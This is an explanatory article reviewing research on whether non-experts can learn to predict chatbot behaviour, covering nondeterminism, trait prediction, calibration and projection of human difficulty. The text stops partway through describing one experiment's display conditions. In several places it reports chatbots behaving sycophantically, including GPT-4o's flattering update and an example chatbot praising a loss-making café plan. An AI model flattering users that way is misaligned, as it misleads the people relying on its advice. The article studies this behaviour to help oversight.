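# Can people learn to predict how AI systems will behave?

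## What it means to predict an AI system's behaviour

Predicting an AI system's behaviour means stating, before the system acts, what it will do in a given case, precisely enough that someone can check. Users constantly make looser predictions, such as that a chatbot will get a sum right, refuse a dangerous request or be kind about a poem, and they are often wrong. Since at least 2017, researchers have asked members of the public to record such predictions and have compared them with what the system did. This comparison lets people practise by predicting, learning what the system did (psychologists call this outcome feedback) and predicting again. The practical question is whether people without training in AI get better with this practice, and at predicting which kinds of behaviour.

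People predict a system's behaviour from a mental model, a working picture of the system that need not match its actual machinery. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) point out in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* that people can use a refrigerator's controls without understanding its thermodynamics. But a mental model must let people work out what the system would do if the input were different.

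### Instructions and chance

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that has learned to continue text by training on a lot of it. Before the user's first message, the model receives a system prompt, which contains standing instructions from whoever set up the chatbot. Anthropic's *System prompts* describes those used in its Claude apps, which supply current information and encourage certain behaviours, such as discussing topics factually. Anthropic publishes one version for each current model, but not the versions for chats with web search, so a user may never see the instructions their chatbot was given. Other people write system prompts for their own chatbots. *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) cites a count of more than 2.7 million personalised chatbots on one platform, Character.AI.

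System prompts are in plain English, which makes their effects look easier to foresee than they are. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and users found it absurdly flattering. This is usually called sycophancy, a tendency to please the user at the expense of truth or good advice. Willison (2025) compared the system prompt from before the fix with its replacement and blamed the old one, which told the model to adapt to the user's "tone and preference". OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) puts more weight on training, and its possible causes include a new reward for replies that users had marked with a thumbs-up. The company rewrote the system prompt as a quick remedy and then withdrew the whole update. Whichever explanation is right, OpenAI did not foresee the problem. Its tests had looked good, and the few expert testers who felt that something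 was off could not identify it as flattery.

Even someone who knows a language model's instructions word for word can't predict its answers with certainty, because they depend partly on chance. The model computes a probability for every candidate next piece of text and then draws one, so the same question can get different answers. Operators can reduce this randomness with a setting called temperature. At zero, the model always picks the most likely piece, but the answers can still differ. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the company's researchers sent one model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens (words or parts of words), after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The texts differed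 because a server processes users' requests together in batches whose size varies with traffic. The batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds up rounded numbers, and the tiny differences that result can change which word the model picks when two are almost equally likely.

That difference wouldn't matter to someone predicting a model's answer about Feynman's birthplace, but other differences do. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) tested 26 small and medium-sized models by asking each the same multiple-choice questions ten times. The small models answered consistently on only about 50 to 80% of the questions, yet a model's total score hardly changed between repetitions. A person could know such a model's score almost exactly and still be unable to predict its answer to a given question. Small changes in wording add to the variation. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift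 in large language models* (2026), the share of distinct outputs from GPT-4o mini at temperature zero rose from 0.24 with identical inputs to 0.57 when the researchers altered the input.

For many questions about a chatbot, then, the right prediction is a probability.

### One chatbot, four questions

Suppose a company sets up a chatbot with the system prompt "Be supportive but honest." A user pastes in a plan for a café. Rent and wages come to £6,000 a month and each cup earns £2, so over a 30-day month the café must sell 100 cups a day to break even. The user expects to sell 40, so the café would lose money. Someone submits the plan ten times, each time in a new conversation. In seven runs the chatbot criticises the plan because sales will not cover costs. In the other three it praises the idea and offers to help with the menu.

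If a chatbot criticises a plan in seven of ten runs, the natural forecast for an eleventh run is a 70% chance of criticism. Praise on that run would not refute the forecast. Ten runs also give only a rough estimate of the rate, because a chatbot that criticised the plan half the time would still produce seven or more criticisms in about one in six sets of ten runs.

Studies of how people deal with AI systems have measured at least four different things, all of which tend to be called "understanding".

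| What the study measures | The question in the café case |
|---|---|
| Failure prediction | Will the chatbot get the break-even figure right? |
| Output prediction | Will the reply criticise the plan? Which figure will it give? |
| Trait prediction | How flattering will the chatbot be, from 0 to 10? |
| Reliance | Does the user drop the plan after reading the reply? |

In *It Takes Two to Tango*, Chandrasekaran, Yadav and colleagues (2017) tested two kinds of prediction on a system that answered questions about pictures. Some participants saw a picture and a question, but not the system's answer, and guessed whether the system would answer correctly. Others had to pick its exact answer from the 1,000 it could give. With no training, people were right 59.9% of the time on the first task and 24.8% on the second. The second result is arguably better, because always naming the system's most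 common answer would have scored only 15.8% on that task, while always guessing that the system would be correct would have scored 61.5% on the first.

The same experiment shows why output prediction is a separate task from failure prediction, not just a harder version of it. The researchers also paired pictures with questions that did not fit them. When asked for the colour of the grass in a picture without grass, the system still had to answer, and it tended to name a dominant colour in the image. A person can learn to predict "blue" there, but the question has no right answer, so there is no failure to predict. In the café case, a user might foresee that the chatbot will say "100 cups" without knowing whether that is correct. An accountant might expect it to get the sum wrong without being able to guess what number it will give.

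A trait summarises behaviour over many replies, so someone can rate the café chatbot's general level of flattery quite accurately and still not know how it will respond to this plan. The rating also depends on how the trait is defined. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses three tests of sycophancy: whether a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, whether it echoes the user's opinions, and whether it soothes the user, avoids direct guidance or accepts a doubtful premise. The café chatbot could pass the first test by standing by its correct arithmetic, yet fail the third by never questioning whether the street needs a café.

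Reliance is how people act on an AI system's advice, not a forecast of what the system will do. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect AI advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes one common measure, which is how often people switch from their own first answer to the AI's. Another is the weight of advice, which is the fraction of the way they move from their first answer towards the AI's. If the user meant to invest £40,000, the chatbot suggests £10,000 and the user settles on £25,000, the weight of advice is one half.

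Being able to predict an AI system's behaviour does not guarantee that people will rely on it well. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people a model's answers to exam questions, with explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. This task is close to failure prediction, but participants had already seen the model's answer. They then answered the questions themselves. When the researchers looked only at cases where the wording of the explanation, from "I am not sure" to "I am sure", matched the model's internal confidence, participants were better at judging whether the model was correct, but their own answers were no more accurate. A person who suspects that answer B is wrong still has to find the right one among A, C and D, and most of these participants did not know the subject.

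### Calibration and discrimination

Probability estimates can be good in two separate ways. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events occur. For example, events given a 70% probability should happen about 70% of the time. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities when the event occurs than when it does not.

Suppose the chatbot replies once to each of ten different business plans and criticises seven. Ana predicts a 70% chance of criticism for every plan, so she is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination. Ben predicts 40% for each of the seven plans the chatbot criticises and 10% for each of the three it praises. His numbers are far too low, but they separate the two groups perfectly. Ben's predictions would therefore be more useful than Ana's for choosing three replies to check for empty praise.

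A forecaster can discriminate between cases only if they differ in some way she can see beforehand. If the ten cases are ten runs of the same café plan, nothing visible in advance distinguishes the runs that will end in praise, so no forecast can do better than Ana's 70% for every run.

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) makes the same distinction for AI models' confidence in their own answers, between knowing the average error rate and knowing which answers are wrong. In its example, a model that is weak at telling its right answers from its wrong ones would have to withhold more than half of its correct answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5%. Steyvers and colleagues found that people were worse at telling them apart than the models' internal confidence was. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, participants who read the models' ordinary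 explanations scored about 0.59 to 0.60, while the models' internal confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78 on the same questions.

Ben's pattern also appears in real data. In the 2025 study by Karny and colleagues, 80 people each wrote a system prompt for an emotional-support chatbot and predicted its traits. Across participants, the predictions correlated positively with the measured levels on all fifteen traits that the researchers could analyse, but they were too high or too low on average for eleven of them. The second finding is less certain because the researchers had to convert answers from a coarse scale before comparing them, which they concede may have pushed the predictions towards the extremes. The conversion would not by itself have created the correlations.

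### What the predictions are marked against

Someone has to decide whether a prediction came true. This is simplest when the system's answer is known to be right or wrong, as with the café's 100 cups. But even then, what counts as right often depends on agreement between people. Chandrasekaran and colleagues, for example, counted the picture system's answer as correct if it matched at least three of ten human answers.

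Researchers can score a prediction against what the system did without deciding what it should have done. Popowski and colleagues had 1,250 people predict which of two unseen posts a social media algorithm would rank higher, then checked their answers against the algorithm's ranking. Predictions about chatbots are harder to score. A chatbot's replies vary, so one run is weak evidence, and somebody must decide whether a reply like "What a brave idea! You might look into footfall" counts as criticism.

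That decision takes a rating, from a person or, more cheaply, from another AI model. Ratings work well at the extremes, but replies in between are harder to rate. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people saw a very large difference between chatbots designed to flatter and chatbots designed not to. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026) reports that AI judges of tutoring replies disagreed in roughly 9 to 14% of cases, mostly where a reply mixed sympathy with correction. A chatbot told to be supportive but honest will often give replies of this kind.

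The last kind of reference is the model's internal activity. Researchers have a model answer the same questions under instructions to flatter and under instructions to be honest, average its internal activity in each condition, and call the difference a "flattery direction". They can then measure how far the model's activity points that way just before it replies. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, prefer this measure to ratings because a model might favour the user's biases without this showing in the text. Their scores closely tracked how strongly the test prompts told the model to show a trait, but this check did not compare the scores with what a reader would find in the replies. The signal for flattery was also weak, since messages written to draw it out raised the helpful assistant's score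 by only 0.06 on average, against 0.66 for empathy. A user who correctly predicts flattering replies could score lower against this reference, and a study that uses it does not directly test whether people can predict what a chatbot will write.

People's sense of how well they understand a system is a poor substitute for any of these. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (2020) cites an experiment in which participants who were more confident in their performance had done worse.

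### Non-experts and their reasons to predict

A non-expert is a person without professional training in AI, but they may be an expert in the field where the AI is used, as an accountant would be with the café plan. Experiments often don't separate these two kinds of expertise. The participants in the exam study by Steyvers and colleagues mostly lacked knowledge of the exam subjects as well. They got 51% of the questions right with GPT-3.5's help, while GPT-3.5 alone got 52%. Results from such a group may understate how well an accountant could do with accounts. Expertise in AI also varies by specialty. Chandrasekaran and colleagues report anecdotally that a specialist in systems that answer questions about pictures predicted failures with 80% accuracy, while a researcher from another area of computer vision reached 60%.

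For someone who oversees an AI system and can check, correct or stop its work, the most obvious use of prediction is deciding which outputs to check. If the café chatbot answers 200 people a day and the accountant has time to read 20 replies, it helps a great deal to know that the chatbot is more lenient with users who mention a sick parent or a lifelong dream. An operator who expects the chatbot to praise three bad plans in ten can also reword the system prompt before launch. Some users need prediction because they cannot check the output themselves. A blind person who asks a vision system what is in a photograph cannot compare the answer with the picture, and has to rely on a sense of which questions the system tends to get wrong.

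## What people expect of AI systems before any training

People form expectations of an AI system before anyone tests how well they can predict it. Someone who writes "be supportive but honest" in a chatbot's instructions already has an idea of how it will talk, and someone who has seen it solve a hard problem will probably trust it with an easier one. Practice can improve people's predictions only where these first guesses are wrong.

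### Guessing a chatbot's traits from its instructions

In a 2025 study by Karny and colleagues, 80 US adults wrote prompts for emotional-support chatbots. Before chatting with their chatbot, they predicted its behaviour on eight scales, each running between two opposite traits, such as sycophancy at 0 and honesty at 10. The researchers treated the ends of the scales as 16 separate traits and compared the predictions with scores they computed from the model's internal activity. They left out "toxic" because none of the chatbots registered any toxicity.

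For empathy, the correlation between predictions and scores was 0.68, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Participants were worse at predicting how high the scores would be. The table lists the eleven errors, each expressed as the average error divided by how much the errors varied between participants. On this scale, 0.2 is small and anything above 0.8 is large. The last column rates the scores from 0 (useless) to 1 (perfect), based on a check described below.

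| Scale | Errors in the predictions | Quality of the score (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| Empathetic / unempathetic | Empathetic too high (0.74) | 0.73 to 0.90 |
| Encouraging / discouraging | Encouraging too high (1.19) | 0.56 to 0.57 |
| Honest / sycophantic | Honest too high (1.06), sycophantic too low (0.42) | 0.56 to 0.57 |
| Factual / hallucinatory | Factual too high (0.98) | 0.34 |
| Funny / serious | Funny too high (1.04), serious too low (1.82) | 0.73 to 0.90 |
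| Casual / formal | Casual too high (1.06), formal too low (0.35) | 0.73 to 0.90 |
| Social / antisocial | Antisocial slightly too high (0.23) | 0.73 to 0.90 |
| Respectful / toxic | Respectful slightly too low | 0.73 to 0.90 |

Five of the eleven errors fit the pronounced optimism bias that Karny and colleagues see in the results. Participants expected too much empathy, encouragement, honesty and factual accuracy, and too little sycophancy. Four other errors concern traits that are neither good nor bad, and the two small ones at the bottom of the table are pessimistic. The errors also overlap. Someone who overestimates a chatbot's honesty will usually underestimate its sycophancy, so one misjudgement can count twice.

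After making their predictions, 42 participants saw a chart of their chatbot's scores. They trusted their chatbot a little more than the other participants trusted theirs (5.60 against 5.13 on a seven-point scale), but they revised their prompts no more often and felt no better able to predict unintended behaviour. Because the chart came after the predictions, the study can't show whether seeing the scores helps people predict better.

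### How the trait scores work

Each trait, like flattery, has its own direction in the model's internal activity. For empathy, the researchers had an AI model write five pairs of system prompts, each with one for compassion and one for detachment. It also wrote forty questions, such as how to support a friend who has just lost a job. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the small model behind the participants' chatbots, answered every question under every prompt, which gave 400 answers. The researchers discarded answers that did not show the requested trait. A model represents the text it processes as long lists of numbers called activations. Subtracting the average activations for the remaining detached answers from the average for the compassionate ones gives a list of numbers, b, that points from detachment towards compassion.

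To score a participant's chatbot, they fed its system prompt to the model, took the activations at the prompt's last token, a, and calculated how far these reach in the direction of b:

s = (a · b) / ‖b‖

The top of the fraction, a · b, is the sum of the products of the matching numbers in the two lists, and the bottom is the length of b. For example, if a = (2, 1) and b = (3, 4), then a · b = 2×3 + 1×4 = 10, the length of b is 5, and the score is 10/5 = 2. A negative score counts towards the opposite trait. The researchers then divided each score by the highest they could get from prompts written to express that trait as strongly as possible, so every scale ended at 1.

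The researchers checked the method with 25 artificial system prompts per scale, which asked for the trait at five strengths. For hallucination, the requested strength explained only about a third of the variation in the scores (R² = 0.34). They used the same prompts to choose which layer of the model to read, which probably makes all these figures a little too favourable.

### How much of the error is real

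Users judge a chatbot by its replies, which can depend on what they bring to the conversation. These scores leave that out because they exist before anyone has typed a message. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), giving a model a profile of the user increased sycophancy in all 14 models, by 0.3 to 21 percentage points. A conversation that revealed the user's persona increased it in 13 of them, by up to 10.5 points, compared with a conversation about science and technology. A participant who expected an honest chatbot could therefore be right for one user and wrong for another, even though the score was the same for both.

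The scores are also weakest for some of the traits that matter most. The finding that people expect too much factual accuracy depends on the hallucination score, and the findings about honesty and sycophancy depend on a score of middling quality. One participant's experience supports the scores. This person asked explicitly for truth and honesty, saw in the chart that the chatbot gave both little priority, and then received false information from it. However, the model is tiny by current standards, with about 3 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). People used to ChatGPT may have expected too much of this chatbot and might have judged a stronger one correctly.

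How the researchers set the top of each scale could also make people look too hopeful. Suppose a participant's prompt gets a raw score of 3 for encouragement. If the most extreme prompt scored 6, the chatbot's final score is 0.5, and a participant who predicted 0.8 has badly overestimated it. If the most extreme prompt had scored 4, the final score would be 0.75 and the same prediction would be nearly right. Karny and colleagues noticed that short prompts scored higher than longer ones with the same meaning, and some of their extreme prompts were only one sentence long. The top of the scale may therefore be too high for participants who wrote several sentences.

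This would make people seem to expect too much of every trait, so it cannot explain why they expected too little seriousness, which was their largest error. That error may come from how the method sets the midpoint between funny and serious. It treats a raw score of zero as the midpoint, but the researchers did not test whether readers would find a chatbot with that score neither funny nor serious. If the real midpoint is elsewhere, the scores could overstate how serious all the chatbots are.

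The correlations are more reliable, because stretching a scale does not change the order of the chatbots on it. Before any training, people can broadly tell which instructions will produce a warmer or funnier chatbot. The correlations don't show whether people can foresee the effect of a small edit, because each participant made predictions for only one chatbot and the correlations compare different people's prompts. One participant complained that changing the prompt altered the character far more than expected.

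It is still uncertain whether people expect AI systems to be more honest than they are. Finding out would require comparing people's expectations with readers' ratings of actual replies. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* provides such ratings. Its readers distinguished flattering chatbots from others. They also noticed a smaller difference between topics, with more sycophancy in conversations about personal matters than in conversations about moral ones.

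### Expecting AI to find hard what people find hard

When people predict whether an AI system will get something right, they often seem to consider how a person would do. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, call this human projection. They tested it with 414 multiple-choice problems from an international mathematics test for schools, and measured each problem's difficulty as the share of adults who got it wrong. They gave every problem once to the August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5, which answered 82% correctly, compared with 67% for the average person. Human difficulty did not predict ChatGPT's mistakes, since it missed about one problem in five whether people found the problems easy or hard.

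Next, 911 people predicted ChatGPT's results and 222 others predicted those of a randomly chosen person. Each participant tried ten problems and estimated the chance that ChatGPT, or the person, had answered each one correctly, with a small bonus for accuracy. The average prediction for ChatGPT was 80%, almost exactly its real score, but participants gave it about a 90% chance on the easiest problems and only 65% on the hardest. They predicted its overall score well but not its results on individual problems, which is roughly the reverse of what Karny and colleagues found for traits. Their predictions correlated with ChatGPT's results, but much more weakly than predictions about people correlated with people's results.

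Dreyfuss and Raux express the error as a weight, λ, between 0 and 1:

perceived difficulty for AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × actual difficulty for AI

Someone with λ = 0 judges an AI system by its own record, and someone with λ = 1 expects it to perform like a person. If 10% of people and 40% of the AI's attempts fail on a problem, someone with λ = 0.5 expects the AI to fail 25% of the time. In the experiment, each 10-point increase in difficulty lowered predicted success by about 3 points for ChatGPT and more than 6 for a person. This difference is consistent with partial projection, but also with participants thinking that ChatGPT was better at mathematics. Among the 10% of participants who were most optimistic about people, predictions for people fell at almost the same rate as the other participants' predictions for ChatGPT.

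Projection also affects what people learn from a single result. Suppose a strong student solves 95% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones, while a weak student solves 80% and 15%. Solving a hard problem is good evidence of ability because the strong student is four times as likely to do it. Solving an easy problem is weak evidence because both students usually do. Failing an easy problem is more informative than failing a hard one, because the weak student is four times as likely as the strong student to fail an easy problem but only about twice as likely to fail a hard one.

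Participants applied this reasoning to ChatGPT. Dreyfuss and Raux asked them to predict how ChatGPT would do on a hard problem, showed them how it had done on a different one, and asked again. The harder the problem they saw was for humans, the more their predictions rose after a success and the less they fell after a failure. Each 10 points of human difficulty added 1.6 points to the rise and took 0.8 points off the fall. Both adjustments would be sensible for a human student but were not for ChatGPT 3.5, because it failed easy problems as often as hard ones.

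### What sixty results changed

Dreyfuss and Raux then let people learn from a long series of results. They sorted the problems into a "blue" set, which people solved 78% of the time, and a "green" set, which people solved 23% of the time. The AI solved 66% of both, so the best policy was to use people for blue problems and the AI for green ones. Participants assigned 60 problems, 30 of each colour, to either a person or the AI, and after each choice they saw whether the solver they picked had succeeded. At the end they decided who should solve ten more problems of each colour, with more money at stake.

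Dreyfuss and Raux prove that someone who fully projects human difficulty onto AI cannot settle on using it for only the easy problems or only the hard ones, even when that would be most profitable. If they see the AI beat people on hard problems, they conclude that it has more ability and expect it to win on easy problems too. If it does badly, they stop using it altogether.

They also varied how human the AI seemed. For 59 participants it was "Morgan", with a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing, and for 58 others it was a "black box". After 60 results, 34% of the Morgan group gave all the problems to the AI, compared with 15% of the black-box group. In the Morgan group, 55% chose the best policy, compared with 73% in the black-box group.

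Not all of the remaining mistakes are evidence of projection. On the blue problems, people were only 12 points better than the AI, which is hard to detect in 30 trials. If a participant had given 15 blue problems to each, the AI would have done at least as well as the people about three times in ten by chance. Participants also saw results only for whichever they had picked. Both groups faced these difficulties, so the difference between the groups is better evidence of projection. The black-box description lowered expectations of the AI in general, but the difference in full adoption remained when the researchers controlled for participants' initial expectations.

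The finding about the best policy is less secure. An earlier and larger sample of 309 people also handed everything to the AI less often when it was a black box, but did not choose the best policy more often. Many of them had misjudged how hard the two sets of problems were for people. Dreyfuss and Raux then repeated the experiment but told participants that the blue problems were at grade-school level and the green ones at high-school level. With this one change, participants chose the best policy more often when the AI was a black box. The results therefore helped these participants only once they knew how the two kinds of problem differed.

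### Mistakes that no person would make

People also seem to judge an AI's mistakes by how understandable they would be coming from a person. Dreyfuss and Raux studied this with Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData.org that matches users' questions to a stock of human-vetted answers. When Dewey makes a bad match, it gives a good answer to the wrong question. Asked which brand of car seat to buy, it might explain where in the car to install the seat or recommend a brand of baby food. Both answers are useless, but a person would be more likely to make the first mistake.

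The researchers collected five pairs of real conversations. Parents had rated the two answers in each pair as equally useless, but one misunderstanding as much more reasonable than the other. The researchers then showed 905 parents and would-be parents three helpful conversations followed by two failures. Half saw reasonable failures and half saw unreasonable ones. Unreasonable failures reduced participants' estimates of the chatbot Dewey's accuracy by 80% more than reasonable ones did, and their trust by 75% more. Afterwards, 39% of those who had seen unreasonable failures chose a link to Dewey over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of those who had seen reasonable ones. Over the next three weeks, 1.3% of the first group and 3.3% of the second used Dewey, or only about 6 and 15 people.

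Dreyfuss and Raux consider the stronger reaction misguided because Dewey is accurate overall and measures the similarity of texts differently from people. Their argument is convincing for Dewey, but the experiment did not compare several chatbots, so it can't rule out that bizarre mistakes are a warning sign in general. A parent who had seen only five conversations also had little other evidence to use.

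### Whether human difficulty is a good guide now

The mathematics experiment used a model from 2023. A current model would answer almost all of these school problems correctly, so a 65% forecast for the hardest ones would now be far too low. Projection is less misleading when AI systems fail on the same problems as people, and newer studies find that on some tasks their failures still partly overlap.

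*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) gave the same everyday reasoning questions to 142 people and 46 language models. Across the models, people's responses helped to predict which questions a model would get right. The match was weaker for the best models, such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2, which got 90% and 87% right, compared with 71% for people. In *SciPredict* (2026), models tried to predict the outcomes of scientific experiments. They were more accurate on experiments that people had rated as easier to predict, but the models' own confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy.

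People and models can also make the same kinds of mistake. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) compared wrong answers on 56 tasks and found that the models' errors fell into categories much as people's did. This similarity may help with output prediction, but it provides little evidence about failure prediction, because the comparison included only tasks on which both people and models had made mistakes.

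Projection is therefore a reasonable starting point for someone who knows nothing else about a system, and Dreyfuss and Raux decline to call it a bias. A person who ignored how hard tasks are for humans and learned about each task separately would avoid the errors of projection, but might need to see many more results to form a useful opinion.

### Expecting more of a machine than of a person

People expect different things of AI than of other people. In the mathematics experiment, they expected more of ChatGPT than of a human at every level of difficulty, and 43% of their predictions for it were exactly 100%. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) found a similar difference in a game where each player picks a number and the winner is whoever comes closest to a set fraction of the average. If all the players expect each other to reason this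 through, they all pick zero. People rarely do, so zero is usually a bad choice against them. Participants chose zero more often against language models than against people, especially if they were good at strategic reasoning. Of the 11 who chose zero against the models, six said that a model could work out that answer, and four expected the models to cooperate so that all the winners could share the prize.

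People also have high expectations of how useful AI will be. In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026), people expected AI help to speed up 18 of 24 tasks, but expected help from a highly intelligent person to speed up only five. On average they thought AI would save more than a minute, but it saved 26 seconds on difficult tasks and nothing on easy ones. These forecasts are about how long people take when working with AI, so someone could get them wrong and still predict the AI's answers well.

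Some expectations come from what people have heard. In 2023, MIT News described an experiment in which researchers gave people identical chatbots but introduced them differently. Participants who had heard something positive about their chatbot rated it better at giving mental health advice. The introduction mattered more for a chatbot based on GPT-3 than for a simpler one. A company's description of its product could shape what users expect before they see a reply.

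### From one answer to the next

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) uses the term "human generalisation function" for a person's belief that a model will answer one question correctly after seeing its answer to another. The researchers drew 16,347 questions from 79 tasks, ranging from law and mathematics to logic puzzles. Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed model would get one question right, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then change their estimate. The survey collected 18,972 of these judgements.

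For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate, so the researchers focused on pairs that were more likely to change it. They trained BERT, a small, older language model, to predict which pairs would do so. It scored 0.81, where chance is 0.5, compared with 0.60 for a method that used only whether the first answer was right. BERT estimated that people change their minds after 46% of wrong answers but only 32% of right ones. It also predicted that a wrong answer in chemistry would affect expectations about a question on metabolism, but that a right answer about a television sitcom would not affect expectations about arithmetic.

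This way of generalising can make a more capable model less reliable in use. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus. Users soon learn to give the first model only arithmetic, so it makes no mistakes. They conclude that the second can do all mathematics and give it single-variable calculus as well, so a larger share of its answers are wrong even though it can do everything the first can. Similarly, Llama-2 70B, a real model, correctly tracked the positions of players who swapped places in a football team, which raised people's confidence, and then failed on an almost identical question.

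To compare eight models, the researchers scored how well people's beliefs matched each model's results:

score = yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

Here y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 otherwise, b is the person's belief that it will be correct, and α is the weight on wrong answers. Setting α to 1 suits someone who will use a model if it is more likely right than wrong (a 50% threshold), while setting it to 99 suits someone who needs to be 99% sure. GPT-4, the most capable of the eight models, did best at the 50% threshold, scoring 0.569 on a scale adjusted to run from 0 to 1. At the 99% threshold it came last with 0.379, while Alpaca, a much weaker model, came first with 0.392.

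Vafa and colleagues conclude that people can become overconfident about the largest models where mistakes do serious harm. The evidence for this is weak. The highest and lowest scores differ by only 0.013, based on 500 sampled pairs of questions, and the comparison uses BERT's estimates of what people would believe. The adjustment also removes the effect of how many mistakes each model makes. At α = 99, the score almost entirely measures how much people would doubt, on average, a model's answers to the questions it gets wrong. GPT-4's low score means that people would be slightly more confident about its wrong answers than about Alpaca's, but GPT-4 could still give far fewer wrong answers. The result does suggest that a better model's mistakes are not necessarily easier to foresee.

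Seeing a series of answers from an AI system on one task can affect what people expect of it on an unrelated task. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people work with what appeared to be one AI system on grammar, travel planning and questions about pictures. The researchers had written its outputs in advance to give it a fixed accuracy on each task. For every 10 points higher that people estimated the system's accuracy at the end of one task, they estimated it 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next. People who generally trusted automation, or knew more about AI, also started with higher estimates. Biswas and colleagues argue that a rational user would start afresh with each task. That is right for their scripted system, but a real system's skill at grammar might be at least weak evidence that it gives good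 travel advice.

Within each task, people moved their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as far as they should have under Bayes' rule, which gives the correct adjustment for someone's starting belief and the evidence they have seen. Suppose a user starts out 80% confident that a chatbot will succeed, as if they had already seen it succeed eight times in ten. If it then fails five times in a row, the total is eight successes in fifteen, and the user's confidence should fall to 53%. A user who moves only half as far would still be 67% confident.

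## What ordinary use teaches without feedback

Dreyfuss and Raux let people choose between a person and an AI to solve a problem, and told them after every choice whether their pick had solved it. People who use a chatbot at home or at work rarely get this feedback. They read the reply, perhaps act on it, and go on to the next question. One might still expect their predictions to improve, as they would with a new colleague after a few weeks.

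### Ten minutes of conversation

In a 2026 experiment, Karny and colleagues asked 246 US adults to rate chatbots before and after talking to them. Each person had two sessions with two different chatbots, both running on the small open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One was a formal, obedient assistant, and the other was a "bold, independent AI" that would play any character the user proposed. Participants read the chatbot's system prompt and rated the chatbot from −10 to +10 on six scales, such as sycophantic to honest and toxic to respectful. They then chatted with it for ten minutes about whatever they liked and rated it again.

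The researchers compared these ratings with scores from the model's internal activity, which they computed in much the same way as in their 2025 study. They put both on a scale from −1 to 1 and calculated each person's root mean squared error (RMSE):

RMSE = √( sum of (rating − score)² over the six traits / 6 )

RMSE squares each error, so large errors count for more. Someone who is off by 0.2 on five traits and by 1.4 on the sixth has an RMSE of 0.6, the same as someone who is off by 0.6 on all six.

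In the first session, nobody saw any scores. The table shows the average errors.

| Rating | Compared with the score | Assistant | Role-play character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the chat | At the start | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| After the chat | At the start | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| After the chat | Averaged over the conversation | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| After the chat | At the last turn | 0.70 | 0.73 |

People's ratings were further from the chatbot's starting scores after the conversation than before it. That comparison is a little unfair, because the second rating was supposed to describe the chatbot's behaviour in the conversation, and a participant who correctly noticed that it had become warmer would be scored as less accurate. The chatbot's average score over the conversation is closer to what participants had to judge, but their errors against that average were no smaller after the conversation than before.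 The conversation therefore didn't visibly improve their ratings, though it is less certain that it made them worse.

Participants also placed the chatbot on the correct side of a scale, such as honest rather than sycophantic, only about 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They did worse with the role-play character than with the assistant. Karny and colleagues attribute this partly to the character's more changeable behaviour, but it was only slightly more changeable. In simulated conversations, a message designed to bring out a trait moved the character's scores by 0.25 on average and the assistant's by 0.23.

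In the second session, a control group of 81 participants again saw no scores. Karny and colleagues describe the group's improvement in accuracy as little to none, yet its members ended the study more confident. On a seven-point scale, their belief that they could predict the chatbot's behaviour rose by 0.41 and their trust by 0.27. The 0.41 increase was only just statistically significant (p = 0.046), so its size is uncertain. The second session also used the other chatbot, so a participant who learned a good deal about the assistant in the first session might have found little use for it with a character that behaved differently.

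### Kind replies and unkind scores

The researchers examined four people who had seen a display of the scores in the second session. One, P224, judged the chatbot to be kind when its score indicated the opposite. This counts as an error in the RMSE, but if the replies really were kind, P224 had described them correctly and might well have predicted the next one.

A separate check suggests that people can judge traits well when the task is simpler. One author and two other researchers read 60 system prompts, each written to ask for one trait at a strength between 1 and 10, and estimated the strength. Their estimates were off by about one point on average. Participants in the main experiment had to judge six traits from a prompt that described a whole character. They also had to guess the model's internal scores on a scale they had never seen in use, so they could recognize that a chatbot was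 polite without knowing whether it would score 0.3 or 0.8.

Part of the error of about 0.6 may therefore come from people not knowing the scale, which chatting could not teach them. The experiment is better evidence about whether conversation teaches people to predict a model's internal scores than about whether it teaches them to predict what the chatbot will write.

### Seeing the scores during the chat

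The other participants in the second session saw one of two displays. Eighty-five saw a fixed chart of the model's scores after it had read the system prompt. The other 80 saw a chart that updated after every message, a line showing how a chosen trait had changed during the conversation, and an alert showing which trait had just changed most.

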